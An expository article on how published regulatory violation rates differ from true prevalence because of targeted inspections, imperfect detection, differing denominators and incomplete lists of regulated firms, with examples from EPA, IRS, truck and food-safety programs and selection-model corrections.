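# Measuring regulatory noncompliance when inspections are selected and detection is imperfect

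## What a violation rate counts

Regulatory noncompliance occurs when a person or organisation fails to follow a rule that binds them. For example, a factory might discharge more waste than its permit allows, a shop might sell cigarettes to a fifteen-year-old, or a taxpayer might leave income off a return. Government agencies look for such failures mainly through inspections, which here cover site visits, audits, test purchases and reviews of records. Many agencies publish what they find as a percentage.

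A violation rate rarely equals the share of everyone subject to the rule who breaks it, though most readers will take it that way. Agencies mostly send inspectors where they expect trouble, which raises the rate, and inspectors miss some violations, which lowers it. Researchers now also publish violation rates for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and they calculate those rates the same way.

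### The terms

The population is everyone or everything a rule covers, such as all the dry cleaners in a state or all the tax returns for a year. Prevalence is the true share of that population in violation, whether or not anyone finds out. People usually want to know prevalence, but no agency can observe it directly. An agency's published violation rate is the number of violations it found divided by the number of inspections it made.

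An agency picks whom to inspect from a sampling frame, its list of regulated parties. It may pick at random, so that each party has a known chance of inspection, or it may target parties because of a complaint, a bad record or a statistical prediction that they are likely to violate. Selection bias is the error that arises when inspected parties violate more or less often than uninspected ones.

An inspection can miss violations or raise false alarms. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of actual violations that an inspection finds. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that an inspection correctly passes, so low specificity means many false alarms. Errors in handling data can also cause false alarms. In notes to its public compliance database, archived in January 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that many Vermont facilities were shown as failing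 to file reports "when in fact they are in compliance". The state's data had not reached the old computer system before EPA switched to a new one.

Prevalence also assumes that someone with full information could say who is in violation, but sometimes that is disputed. US coal plants needed a new pollution permit if they had "modified" their equipment. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles 2022) describes some two decades of litigation over whether particular plants had done so.

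### From the true rate to the published one

An inspector can report a violation at a firm in two ways. The firm is violating and the inspector finds it, or the firm is complying and the inspector wrongly cites it. Write v for the violation rate among the inspected firms, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Adding the two routes gives

P(violation found | inspected) = v·s + (1 − v)(1 − c)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the law of total probability.

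In a hypothetical population of 10,000 firms subject to one rule, 1,000 are violating it, so prevalence is 10%. The agency inspects 500 firms that it has reason to suspect, and 200 of them are violating the rule, so v is 40%. Its inspectors find 60% of violations and raise no false alarms (s = 0.6, c = 1). They catch 120 firms, and the agency publishes a violation rate of 120/500, or 24%.

If the same inspectors visited 500 randomly chosen firms, about 50 would be in violation, the inspectors would catch about 30 of them, and the agency would publish a violation rate of about 6%. The targeted figure is more than double the true rate of about 10%, while the random figure is about 60% of it, even though the firms behaved identically and the inspectors were equally good in both cases.

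Dividing the 120 detected violators by all 10,000 firms instead gives 1.2%, which treats every firm the agency never visited as compliant. A violating firm enters this figure only if an inspector visits (200 chances in 1,000) and then detects the violation (60%). The combined chance is 12%, and with a prevalence of 10%, that gives 1.2%. *Detectability, Non-Response, and Inclusion Probabilities*, a university lecture on survey sampling, explains that the chance of counting a thing is the chance of sampling it times the chance of detecting it once sampled, and that ignoring detection tends to underestimate the total.

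The lecture's examples are plant surveys, which differ from inspections in how missed cases affect the data. A botanist who overlooks a larkspur leaves it out of the data, so an average over the remaining plants can still be right if every plant was equally easy to overlook. An inspector who overlooks a violation counts the firm as compliant, so missed violations always lower the violation rate. If there are no false alarms, the 1.2% is still useful as the lowest prevalence consistent with the agency's findings.

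The published rate equals prevalence if the inspected firms violate at the same rate as the population and inspection makes no errors of either kind. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the errors happen to cancel. Suppose the agency targets less sharply, so that 83 of the 500 firms it inspects are violating. At 60% detection it catches 50 and publishes 10%, which is correct. Or suppose it inspects at random, catches 30 of the 50 violators, and wrongly cites 20 of the 450 compliant firms. It again publishes 10%, but 20 of the 50 firms it cites are compliant. The published rate alone does not distinguish either case from an error-free random audit.

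False alarms weigh most where violations are rare, because there are so many compliant cases to be wrong about. In a worked example, Edwards and colleagues take 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 of whom tested positive on a rapid HIV test, a rate of 5.3%. The test's specificity was about 97%, which sounds excellent, yet allowing for both kinds of error brings the estimate down to 2.4%. (The specificity figure comes from only 32 uninfected people, and the standard error on the result is 3.7 percentage points, so the direction of the correction is more instructive than its size.)

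The same formula shows why trends are hard to interpret. If better training raises the detection rate in the running example from 60% to 80%, the published rate rises from 24% to 32% even though no firm has changed its behaviour.

Practitioners call the share of inspections that find a violation the hit rate. Giles reports that some states have argued for years, probably decades, for treating it as the noncompliance rate of a whole sector. Giles's counterexample is a state that selects 100 of its 1,000 facilities for inspection and finds 25 in violation. Giles puts the true rate anywhere between 5% and 90%. The strict limits are slightly wider, at 2.5% and 92.5%, because the other 900 facilities could all be complying or all be violating.

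An agency can also reduce the selection problem by inspecting nearly everyone. EPA (2006), in *Expanding the Use of Outcome Measurement*, found that state environmental agencies had statistically valid rates only where they inspected at least 80% of a regulated population, which it called a "near census". But even if inspections of 80% of firms are perfect and find 10% of those firms in violation, prevalence among all firms could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the uninspected firms are in violation.

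### Firms, visits, rules and severity

So far, each firm in the example has had one inspection with one verdict. Real inspections check many requirements, and agencies may revisit firms. Suppose each of the 500 targeted inspections covers 20 requirements, and inspectors find 180 violations across 120 firms, 30 of which have at least one serious violation. The agency then revisits all 120 firms and finds every violation corrected. At least five different violation rates can be calculated from these inspections and revisits.

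| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with any violation found, per firm inspected | 120 / 500 | 24% |
| Violations found, per firm inspected | 180 / 500 | 36 per 100 |
| Visits that found a violation, return visits included | 120 / 620 | 19.4% |
| Requirements found broken, per requirement checked in the first round | 180 / 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Firms with a serious violation found, per firm inspected | 30 / 500 | 6% |

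None of these is wrong. An agency that quietly moved from the first row to the fourth would appear to have nearly abolished violations.

Roadside truck checks show how the rate depends on what is counted. In May 2026 inspectors across North America carried out 54,575 inspections in a three-day campaign whose results the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance publishes. An "out-of-service" violation is serious enough to keep the vehicle or driver off the road until someone fixes it. According to Truckers News' *Roadcheck results* (2026), inspectors took 10,350 vehicles out of service for 13,924 vehicle violations across the three countries. The rate is 19% if we count vehicles, as in FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026), and about 26 per 100 inspections if we count violations.

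The denominator also varies for drivers. FleetOwner gives 94.2% of drivers as free of out-of-service violations, which implies that 5.8% had one. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* (2026) reports 6% for the same 3,184 drivers because it divides by the 53,271 inspections that included a driver check. The choice of denominator matters more for the most common driver offence, a missing medical certificate, which made up 27% of driver out-of-service violations and turned up in roughly 2% of driver inspections. The Alliance made it an out-of-service condition only in 2025, so comparing driver out-of-service violations before and after that year would partly measure the reclassification.

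Subtracting a violation rate from 100% does not give a compliance rate. Giles points out that an inspector can see smoke coming from a stack without checking whether the plant filed every report on time. Inspectors found no out-of-service violation on the 81% of trucks that passed in May 2026, but some of those trucks will have had lesser faults, and some will have had serious ones that nobody noticed.

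The violation rate also depends on the size of the unit counted, because a larger unit has more chances to violate. If each plant has a 10% chance of violating, independently of the others, a company with ten plants has a 65% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Giles counts 18 of the 25 largest US coal-power companies, or 72%, as serious violators of the Clean Air Act because EPA or an environmental group sued them. EPA alleged violations at over half of the individual generating units it investigated. Both figures rest on allegations, and their denominators differ, but a reader who applied the company figure to plants would probably overstate how many plants were involved.

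Counting only the more severe violations can change a rate more than any of this. The roughly 7,000 largest dischargers under the US Clean Water Act must report their own discharges, usually monthly. Giles notes that between 72% and 75% of them reported at least one violation in each year from 2013 to 2021, while the rate of "significant" noncompliance has for many years been between 20% and 25%. The rate also depends on how serious violations are measured. For underground fuel and chemical tanks, the serious violation rate was around 28% on EPA's older measure and about 50% on the more complete one that is replacing it.

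Regulated parties have an interest in the choice. While EPA was preparing its 2006 report, the American Chemistry Council, an industry body, proposed rates based on the number of compliance obligations a facility has. This measure, in the fourth row of the table, will nearly always give the lowest violation rate. It is still useful because it shows how often a given duty goes unmet and distinguishes a plant with one late form from a plant with fifty leaks. EPA declined to produce a single "universal compliance rate" covering all violations across everything it regulates, because it judged that the cost would far outweigh any benefit. I think the number would also have had no clear meaning if the unit were a lead pipe in one program and a refinery in the next.

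### Firms that appear in no rate

Everything above assumes that the agency has a complete list of its 10,000 firms. Often it does not, and even random inspections cannot reach a firm missing from the sampling frame. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *frame error*.

The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) requires states to send underage buyers into a random sample of tobacco shops and report how many sell to them. Nearly every state draws the sample from a list. SAMHSA's *Guide for a Synar Sampling Frame Coverage Study* (2006) gives an example in which the list covers 70% of shops, and 20% of listed shops and 35% of unlisted shops sell to minors. The true violation rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 35% = 24.5%, but the survey can estimate only the 20% rate among listed shops. In general, the error is the share of the population missing from the list times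 the difference in violation rates between unlisted and listed parties, here 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points.

More inspections do not help, because they only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number. With the largest standard error that SAMHSA allows, a nominal 95% one-sided interval would contain the true rate in this example only 20.5% of the time, and a more precise survey would contain it even less often. The opposite fault, a list that includes shops that have closed or stopped selling tobacco, is much less harmful because inspectors discover it when they arrive and analysts can allow for it.

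A coverage study measures how many shops a list misses by searching for shops without using the list. SAMHSA's procedure is to draw a sample of small areas, walk or drive every street in them, record each shop that sells tobacco and admits minors, and then compare the results with the list. The share of those shops that appear on the list is the coverage rate, which SAMHSA requires to be at least 80%. States that sample from lists must repeat the study, normally every three years; the Wyoming Survey & Analysis Center (2016) carried out one such study. Because a coverage study doesn't measure how often the missing shops break the law, the size of the error in the violation rate remains unknown.

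Environmental regulation has the same problem on a far larger scale. EPA's enforcement office estimated in 2001 that it was responsible for about 41.1 million regulated entities. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2005) found in *Limited Knowledge of the Universe of Regulated Entities* that the agency's compliance databases held records on only 1.6 million of them, under 4%. The 41.1 million total counted some facilities more than once and was added up incorrectly (the table's entries came to 41.8 million). For pesticides, the count of commercial establishments included only those that had registered, and nobody knew how many had not. In five of the six program areas the Inspector General examined, EPA could not determine an overall level of compliance.

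A violation rate can rise or fall just because the count of regulated entities in its denominator changes. EPA's count of businesses that make, process, distribute or use chemicals, one of the groups it regulates, rose from 3.8 million to 6.1 million between 2001 and 2005. If the number of known violators had stayed the same, violators per business would have fallen by 38%. More recently, the US Government Accountability Office, in *Environmental Protection*, put the number of entities that EPA and the states oversee at about 1.2 million. EPA's earlier total across all groups was tens of millions higher. Closures cannot explain that gap, so the two counts must define the regulated population very differently.

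Frame error probably makes published violation rates too low in most cases. The EPA Office of Inspector General suggested that entities which realise the regulator does not know about them may be less likely to comply, and an operator who skips registration has already broken one rule. But a small workshop may be missing from the list only because it is new, and may have little to violate. The better-run programs at least state the limits of their lists. The Inspector General's later review, *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007), records that the tobacco rates describe only the "known eligible outlets". On that basis the national rate of sales to minors was 10.9% in 2006, with shops that no state had listed left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

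## Why targeted and random inspections give different rates

An agency with a complete list of firms still has to decide which of them to visit. In the running example, 500 targeted inspections gave a published rate of 24% and 500 random ones gave 6%, with prevalence at 10% throughout. The gap depends on how much likelier a violating firm is than a compliant one to get an inspection. By Bayes' rule,

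odds of violation among inspected firms = odds in the population × R

where R is the violating firms' chance of inspection divided by the compliant firms' chance. A prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The agency visited 200 of the 1,000 violating firms (20%) and 300 of the 9,000 compliant ones (3.3%), so R is 6. The odds among inspected firms become 6 to 9, which is the 40% in the example, and inspectors who find 60% of violations turn that into 24%. A random draw has an R of 1 and leaves the odds alone.

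Suppose the agency buys better data and R doubles to 12. Then 57% of the firms it inspects are violating and the published rate rises to 34%, though no firm has changed its behaviour. Britain's truck inspectorate, then called the Vehicle and Operator Services Agency, wrote that its prohibition rate rises as its targeting improves, and used the rate to measure the targeting (VOSA, 2013). A prohibition is an order to stop using a vehicle until it is fixed. This use of the rate is sensible, but the rate would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of the condition of Britain's trucks, because better targeting raises it even if the trucks are no worse.

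More recent British figures are harder to interpret. *DVSA*, a slide presentation by Barlow, the inspectorate's head of vehicle policy, shows that roadside and other encounters fell from 105,463 in 2021/22 to 63,750 in 2024/25, though data for the last year were not quite complete. Over the same period, defects and offences rose from 80 to 109 per 100 encounters. Better targeting, worse trucks or more thorough checks could each explain this pattern.

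### How agencies choose whom to inspect

Many agencies use past record to decide whom to inspect. *Determinants of Facility Level Environmental Inspections* (Pitois, 2012) describes an early model, published by Harrington in 1988, in which the regulator sorts polluters into a good group and a bad group and inspects the bad group more. This raises the published violation rate above what random inspections would give, as long as past violators remain more likely to violate. The model also predicts that firms in the good group have less reason to comply, because they are less likely to be caught. If their compliance fell, the published rate would barely change, because few of the inspections happen in that group.

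A risk score does the same with more data. In 2007 the EPA Office of Inspector General described how the US truck safety regulator ranked trucking companies on 30 months of crashes, inspections and enforcement cases. A companion system turned the ranking into a red, yellow or green light for roadside inspectors. Companies with no data also got a red light, and some were presumably just new, which would lower the violation rate among red-light companies. Because the score was meant to predict crashes, it raised the violation rate only to the extent that crashes and violations are correlated.

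Inspectors' own judgement can target violations better than either, if the violation leaves visible signs. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) pull aside animals at slaughter when they suspect illegal drug residues. According to FSIS's *Annual Sampling Summary Report* for fiscal year 2024, laboratories also tested for PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, in some of the cattle samples these inspectors collected. FSIS counts those results as equivalent to random ones because an inspector's suspicions about a cow are unrelated to whether it contains PFAS. In the formula, R is well above 1 for drugs and about 1 for PFAS in the same kind of sample, so a sample can be biased for one violation but not for another.

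A fixed inspection cycle avoids selection if the agency completes it. As of 2008, EPA aimed to inspect every major water polluter comprehensively at least once every two years. Two full years of these inspections would cover all of them, though firms could anticipate the visits. In Illinois, where practice was looser, Pitois found that past violations had little to do with how often a plant was inspected, while travel time and type of industry did matter. A violation rate based on those inspections would still have some bias, and we can't tell its direction without knowing whether plants near an inspector's office violate less often than remote ones.

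When inspections follow complaints, people outside the agency determine which businesses are inspected. A worker who complains about unpaid overtime has to know the rule, notice the breach and be willing to report an employer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 garment workshops and 200 of 1,000 restaurants underpay their workers. If workers complain at 2% of the underpaying workshops and 30% of the underpaying restaurants, the agency hears about 8 workshops and 60 restaurants. Assuming all the complaints are sound, inspectors find a violation on every visit in both industries. The published rate of 100% doesn't show how common underpayment is in either industry, and the number of complaints wrongly suggests that it is more common in restaurants.

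Complaints led to about 75% of investigations by the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division at the time of the Inspector General's review. The division added surveys of employers that statisticians selected at random, partly to find violations affecting workers who do not complain.

### Running a random program

*Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022) describes the National Research Program, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to find out how accurately people report their income tax. The program samples only from filed individual returns, so the IRS needs a separate estimate of the unpaid tax of people who don't file.

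The IRS divides the frame into strata, groups that it can sample at different rates, and draws returns at random from each. It drew about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and about 14,000 a year starting with tax year 2006. Analysts can pool several of the smaller samples to get similar precision. The 2016 study covered only returns involving certain tax credits, so its results do not represent all taxpayers for that year.

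Audits of randomly chosen returns have to be wider than ordinary audits, which concentrate on whatever made the return look suspicious. A return drawn by chance may have nothing suspicious about it. IRS staff compare each sampled return with reports from employers, banks and other third parties, and mark whatever doesn't match or looks odd. They also mark some items every time, mostly kinds of income that no third party reports. The resulting list is usually longer than it would be in an ordinary audit of the same return, and the examiner can add to it. Returns with a few simple questions are audited by post or telephone, and complicated ones in a meeting with an examiner.

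If everything on a simple return matches and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS accepts it without contacting the taxpayer. This spares many people an audit, but it means the IRS treats the return as correct when it may leave out cash that nobody else reported. The audits also miss some income, so the IRS adds an estimate for it.

Tax audits give a poor comparison of random and targeted rates because the random audits are also wider in scope. Random selection lowers the rate of noncompliance found, but a more thorough audit raises it.

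After the audits comes weighting. Suppose the population of 10,000 firms consists of 1,000 large ones, of which 28% are violating, and 9,000 small ones, of which 8% are. Prevalence is 10%, as before. The agency wants to learn about large firms, so it draws 250 from each group, and its inspectors make no errors. They find 70 violators among the large firms and 20 among the small ones, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%. To undo the uneven draw, the agency weights each firm by one over its chance of selection. A large firm had a 1 in 4 chance and stands for 4 firms, while a small firm had a 1 in 36 chance and stands for 36:

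(70 × 4 + 20 × 36) / 10,000 = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

Simply dividing violations by inspections can give a badly wrong rate, even with a random sample. The agency can correct the rate from a random sample because it knows every firm's chance of selection, which it usually does not know in a targeted program.

Some populations, such as the trucks on the road on a given day, have no list to sample from. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) samples places and times instead. Each area gets quotas by day of the week and time of day, in proportion to truck traffic, and examiners pick vehicles at random from those passing the site (DVSA, 2024). A truck that drives twice as far is twice as likely to be stopped, so the survey estimates defective trucks' share of truck mileage. DVSA warns that this figure cannot be converted into a share of trucks or of operators.

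The randomness of the sample also depends on the person choosing the vehicles. DVSA's *Commercial vehicle fleet compliance checks, 2020 to 2022* (2024) acknowledges some doubt about whether examiners can choose vehicles randomly. One plausible reason is that, after years of looking for noncompliant trucks, they may find it hard to stop one that looks well maintained.

Sampling by place also makes estimates less precise, because vehicles from one site or owner tend to be alike. In 2020 to 2022, DVSA checked 608 buses at their depots and estimated that 5.3% had a serious defect, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 8.7%. If the buses had been independent of each other, the interval would have been about 3.5% to 7.1%. The sample gave about the same precision as 160 independent buses would have.

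### Agencies that publish both rates

British truck checks offer the closest comparison because the same inspectorate runs both targeted and random checks and issues prohibitions in both. Transport Operator's *In depth* (2013) gives results from ordinary checks in 2012/13, which went disproportionately to operators with a bad record. DVSA's *Fleet Compliance Checks 2013/14* gives results from random checks the following year. For a later comparison, DVSA's *How do commercial fleets measure up?* gives undated rates from ordinary checks, and DVSA's *Commercial vehicle fleet compliance checks, 2018 to 2020* (2021) gives rates from random checks. The table also includes FSIS's fiscal 2024 tests of ready-to-eat meat and poultry for *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that makes the product illegal to sell.

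| What inspectors checked | Ordinary or targeted | Random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trucks, 2012/13 against 2013/14 | 29.5% | 10.2% | 2.9 |
| Foreign trucks, same years | 36% | 17.7% | 2.0 |
| British trucks, undated against 2018–20 | 24.75% | 11.4% | 2.2 |
| British trailers, undated against 2018–20 | 25.85% | 15.0% | 1.7 |
| Listeria, products chosen by risk | 0.37% | 0.22% | 1.6 |
| Listeria, plants under suspicion | 3.56% | 0.22% | 16 |

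The two sets of truck figures are not fully comparable. According to DVSA's *Vehicle enforcement data for Great Britain*, the ordinary figures exclude vehicles that examiners "sifted", presumably by looking them over and letting them go. Excluding trucks that look sound raises the rate, but this cannot explain much of the gap. Counting the sifted trucks would lower the rate from 29.5% to 10.2% only if examiners had sifted about 71,000 British trucks, none with a serious defect, on top of the 37,559 they checked.

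Published comparisons of targeted and random rates can confuse percentages with percentage points. Commercial Motor's *Number of trucks stopped by DVSA drops by 20* cites a statement from the inspectorate's 2012/13 accounts that the prohibition rate was almost 18% higher at targeted checks than at random ones. With a random rate of 10.2%, that would literally mean a targeted rate of about 12%. Other figures from the time are consistent with the statement only if it means 18 percentage points.

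Putting the first row into the formula gives an R of 3.7. A British truck with a defect that an examiner would find was nearly four times as likely to get an ordinary check as a truck without one. For foreign trucks, R was 2.6. Transport Operator notes that the inspectorate had risk scores for British operators but was only starting to build a similar picture of foreign ones.

The uneven targeting also distorts the comparison between the two fleets. Foreign trucks look about 20% worse than British ones on the ordinary figures, but about 70% worse on the random figures. The common defense of targeted rates, that they are at least good for comparing groups, holds only if the agency targets every group equally well.

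Rates from random inspections of British trucks have changed little: 8.9% in VOSA's results for 2006/07, 11.4% in 2018 to 2020, and 9.1% in 2020 to 2022. Some targeted rates published alongside them are much higher. For example, DVSA rated 71.5% of its visits to check how operators maintain their vehicles as unsatisfactory. SOE's *Enforcement*, an article from a British engineers' society, quotes a warning that these visits do not measure the industry's compliance, because the inspectorate targets operators it suspects of breaking the rules.

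In the Listeria rows, products chosen by risk tested positive in 30 of 8,214 samples and randomly chosen products in 8 of 3,589, a difference that chance could easily produce. The random group also includes products that nothing touches after the step that kills bacteria, and these are safer to begin with. The last row is much stronger evidence of a difference. At plants where FSIS already had a positive result or some other cause for concern, 18 of 506 samples were positive.

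FSIS's drug residue tests don't allow a fair comparison of random and targeted inspection, because the two groups of animals are tested differently. In fiscal 2024, random scheduled sampling found violations in 25 of 6,188 samples (0.40%), while inspectors who picked out suspicious animals found violations in 276 of 104,154 (0.26%). Scheduled samples go straight to a laboratory, where eight methods together cover about 250 chemicals, but most of the suspicious animals get only a quick swab test at the plant. Inspectors sent 1,573 samples on to the laboratory, and 17.5% of those were in violation. The targeted rate is therefore 0.26% or 17.5%, depending on whether it counts all the suspicious animals or only the samples sent to the laboratory, and neither is comparable with the scheduled rate.

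The 0.40% has a problem of its own. FSIS took 318 samples from very young calves and 418 from young chickens, though Americans eat vastly more chickens. The calves supplied 6 of the 25 violations and the chickens 1. Without weights for the number of animals slaughtered, the total does not describe the meat supply. (FSIS was still publishing both sets of residue results in 2026, as FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) records.)

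### What a random inspection costs

Few environmental agencies could produce such a table. In 2007, when the Inspector General asked why EPA had no valid compliance rates for most of what it regulates, the agency blamed incomplete lists, the cost of national inspections and a shortage of statisticians. It also depended on the states, which carried out most inspections but did not have to report all of them. Collecting data from the states required approval from the White House budget office, and the states' planning years differed from EPA's. The agency had run pilot studies in a few industries, such as oil refining and steel, between 2000 and 2004, but had done little beyond that.

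The states objected to random inspections in principle, because some of the selected sites would turn out to be in compliance. They thought inspectors' time was better spent where they knew or suspected problems. EPA denied that it was resistant to random inspections, but made much the same argument in its reply. It said that because the number of inspectors is limited, "every random inspection conducted means sacrificing a targeted inspection likely to identify violations".

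In the running example, the agency's 500 targeted inspections catch 120 violators, and 500 random ones would catch 30. The agency can make the violators it catches stop polluting or pay their workers. If it gave up targeting to get a statistic free of selection bias, it would catch 90 fewer.

If an agency's targeted inspections find violations 24% of the time and its random ones 6%, making 100 of its 500 inspections random should reduce the number of violators it catches from about 120 to 102 (96 from targeted visits and 6 from random ones). The loss is smaller if the agency drops its least promising targets first. The agency also learns whether its targeting works, because a 24% hit rate is only impressive if random visits find violations less often. DVSA gives this check on targeting as one of the main reasons for its random inspections, along with finding new areas to target.

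The Inspector General found that other regulators were also using random inspections, after overcoming resistance from their own managers and field staff. The Agriculture Department's border program calculated two rates of pest entry into the country, one from regular inspections and one from extra random ones, and looked into the reasons for any difference. The truck and wage regulators told the Inspector General that random inspections had confirmed known risks and revealed unknown ones. The Wage and Hour Division began its surveys with farming, clothing and health care. It settled on repeating them every five years because yearly surveys left no time to act on the results.

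The Inspector General's review collected encouraging examples but did not evaluate whether the methods were valid. One example looks weaker in light of the appendix. According to the main text, the workplace safety regulator spent 55% of its resources on inspections from statistical samples. The appendix calls these inspections "programmed", and most of the selection rules it describes pick out workplaces with high injury rates or a record of severe violations. Even a random sample of such workplaces gives a noncompliance rate only for that group.

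EPA accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and promised a plan to expand its use of statistically valid rates by the end of 2007. Some states were still defending hit rates when Giles wrote in 2022.

How many inspections to make random depends on what the agency wants to know. In *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, Braza and Krafve (2013), two analysts at the US Government Accountability Office, use a simulation to explore the split between random and targeted inspections. In their model, data from the random inspections are used to predict how long an inspection of every other facility would take and how many violations it would find. The agency then ranks those facilities by expected violations per hour. The random inspections therefore contribute to targeting as well as taking time away from it. An agency that bases its predictions only on facilities it already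 suspected will have little relevant data for the others.

The 100 random inspections in the example are enough to check whether targeting finds violators more often than random selection, because the gap between 24% and 6% is large. They are far too few to track changes in the rate over time. With 6 violators in 100 visits, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 12%, and detecting a fall from 6% to 5% would take thousands of random visits a year. An agency that cannot carry out that many has to use its targeted results and try to correct them with a statistical model.

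## Estimating the whole population from inspections that were not random

To correct for targeting, an analyst has to supply a number that inspections never produce: how often the uninspected firms violate. Prevalence is a weighted average,

prevalence = share inspected × rate among inspected firms + share uninspected × rate among uninspected firms

The agency in the running example inspects 5% of its firms, so 95% of the weight falls on a rate that nobody has observed. Analysts fill the gap with an assumption. Strong assumptions give a single estimate, and weak ones give only a range. (To keep selection apart from detection, inspectors in the examples below make no errors unless the example gives a detection rate.)

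### Reweighting by recorded traits

Suppose again that 1,000 of the 10,000 firms are large, with 28% of them violating, and 9,000 are small, with 8% violating. The agency inspects 400 large firms and 100 small ones. It finds 112 violators among the large firms and 8 among the small, so it publishes a rate of 120/500, or 24%. An analyst who knows the size of every firm can see that each inspected large firm stands for 2.5 firms and each inspected small one for 90:

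(112 × 2.5 + 8 × 90) / 10,000 = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

The arithmetic is the same as for a stratified random sample, except that the analyst works out each firm's chance of inspection afterwards, from who got inspected. The answer is right only if, among firms of the same size, violators were no likelier to be inspected than anyone else. In general the method needs

P(violation | traits, inspected) = P(violation | traits)

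where the traits are whatever the analyst has on record. It also needs some inspections of every type of firm, because no weight can stand in for a group that inspectors never visited.

Now suppose inspectors picked the 100 small firms from tips that no database records, and 40 of them were violating. The published rate is 152/500, or 30.4%. Reweighting gives (280 + 3,600)/10,000, or 38.8%, which is even further from the true 10% because it applies the 40% violation rate among firms with tips against them to all 9,000 small firms.

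Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, gives a tax example. The tax agency flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable donations. An experienced examiner finds genuine receipts attached to half of the flagged returns and sends only the other half for audit, where auditors find that donations were overstated by 25% on average. Nobody enters the receipts in the database. An analyst using the database sees the same large donations on audited and unaudited returns, and wrongly concludes that donations on the unaudited returns are overstated by 25% too.

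Reweighting is easier to defend where the agency picks its targets from the same data that the analyst uses. Tagliaferri, Scacciatelli and Alaimo Di Loro (2019), in *VAT tax gap prediction*, argue that this is true of the Italian Revenue Agency, which audits around 2% of the taxpayers they study and keeps its criteria confidential. They train one model on all taxpayers to predict who gets audited, and another on the audited taxpayers to predict how much turnover each should have declared, giving extra weight to kinds of taxpayer that the agency rarely audits. Their method predicted turnover better than the agency's existing one. But only an audit reveals what a taxpayer should have declared, so nobody could check the predictions for the other 98% or so.

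Reweighting can do little when inspectors act on information that the analyst lacks, as an example from Poland shows. *Estimation of the Size of Informal Employment Based on Administrative Records* (Beręsewicz and Nikulin, 2019) uses the National Labour Inspectorate's 2016 inspections to estimate how many companies employ people without a formal contract or social insurance registration. The inspectorate chooses companies partly on complaints, notifications from other authorities, online forums and local knowledge. It inspected about 26,000 of some 870,000 companies and found informal workers at almost 32% of those it inspected. Reweighting by industry, size, district and the local rate of complaints raised the figure to 34.5%.

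The figure probably did not fall because the rate of informal employment was high in every size group. In the study's counts, inspectors found informal workers at about 31% of the smallest companies they visited and about 42% of the largest, with the other two groups in or very near that range. Reweighting by size cannot bring the total below the lowest group's rate. So either about a third of Polish companies employ people informally, or inspectors are good at choosing the suspicious companies within each group. Beręsewicz and Nikulin think the 32% is obviously too high.

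### Selection models

A selection model tries to allow for the tips and hunches as well. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. It gives each firm two scores:

inspection score = effect of recorded traits + u

violation score = effect of recorded traits + e

The agency inspects a firm if its inspection score is above zero. The firm is violating if its violation score is above zero, but the analyst learns whether a firm is violating only if it is inspected. The terms u and e stand for the unrecorded influences on the two scores, and Heckman assumed they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded factors that attract inspectors tend to go with violations. If ρ is zero, recorded traits account for any relationship between inspection and violation, which is the same assumption used in reweighting.

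Heckman's original model was for amounts, such as unpaid tax. There the outcome equation gives the amount itself, and the average among inspected firms with given traits is

effect of recorded traits + ρσ × λ(z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of e, and z is the part of the inspection score that comes from recorded traits, scaled so that u has a standard deviation of 1. The last term, λ(z), is the normal density at z divided by the normal cumulative probability at z. It is about 2.4 for a firm whose record gave it a 2% chance of inspection, 0.8 for a 50% chance, and 0.05 for a 98% chance. It is larger for firms with harmless records because, if inspectors visited one anyway, something else about it was probably suspicious. The analyst calculates λ for each inspected firm, estimates ρσ by regression, and leaves that term out when predicting for the whole population.

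To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs similar firms that had different chances of inspection for reasons unrelated to violation. Suppose one regional office has 10,000 firms, inspects 500 and finds 200 violators. A second office has 10,000 similar firms but more staff, so it inspects 2,000 and finds 500 violators. Both offices start with the firms they suspect most. The extra 1,500 inspections found 300 violators, so the violation rate is 20% among these less suspected firms, compared with 40% among the 500 most suspected. The analyst can use this drop to estimate how closely inspectors' suspicions track violations, and therefore roughly how many violators there are among the firms that neither office visited.

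Staffing works here because it affects whether a firm is inspected but not whether it breaks the rules. The comparison would be misleading if the second office got more staff because its region had a bad record, or if its inspectors scared firms into complying.

Without such a variable, the model can separate selection from violation only by the curvature of λ. Tagliaferri and colleagues point out that λ is close to a straight line over a wide range, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the recorded traits. Small errors elsewhere in the model can then produce large errors in ρ. They consider this a serious problem for Italian tax data, where the same traits influence both the agency's choice and the amount undeclared.

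Beręsewicz and Nikulin assume that district and the local complaint rate affect inspection but not violation. They include industry and company size in both the inspection and violation equations, and local unemployment only in the violation equation. They use a copula, a formula for joining two distributions, instead of Heckman's joint normal distribution. A copula can link extreme values more tightly at one end than at the other. With this model, the estimated share of companies in violation drops from 34.5% to 5.7%, with an interval of 4.6% to 7.1%.

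The interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Estimates ranged from 3.1% to 11.5% across the five copulas tested, and the chosen copula fitted the data only slightly better than one that gave 4.7%.

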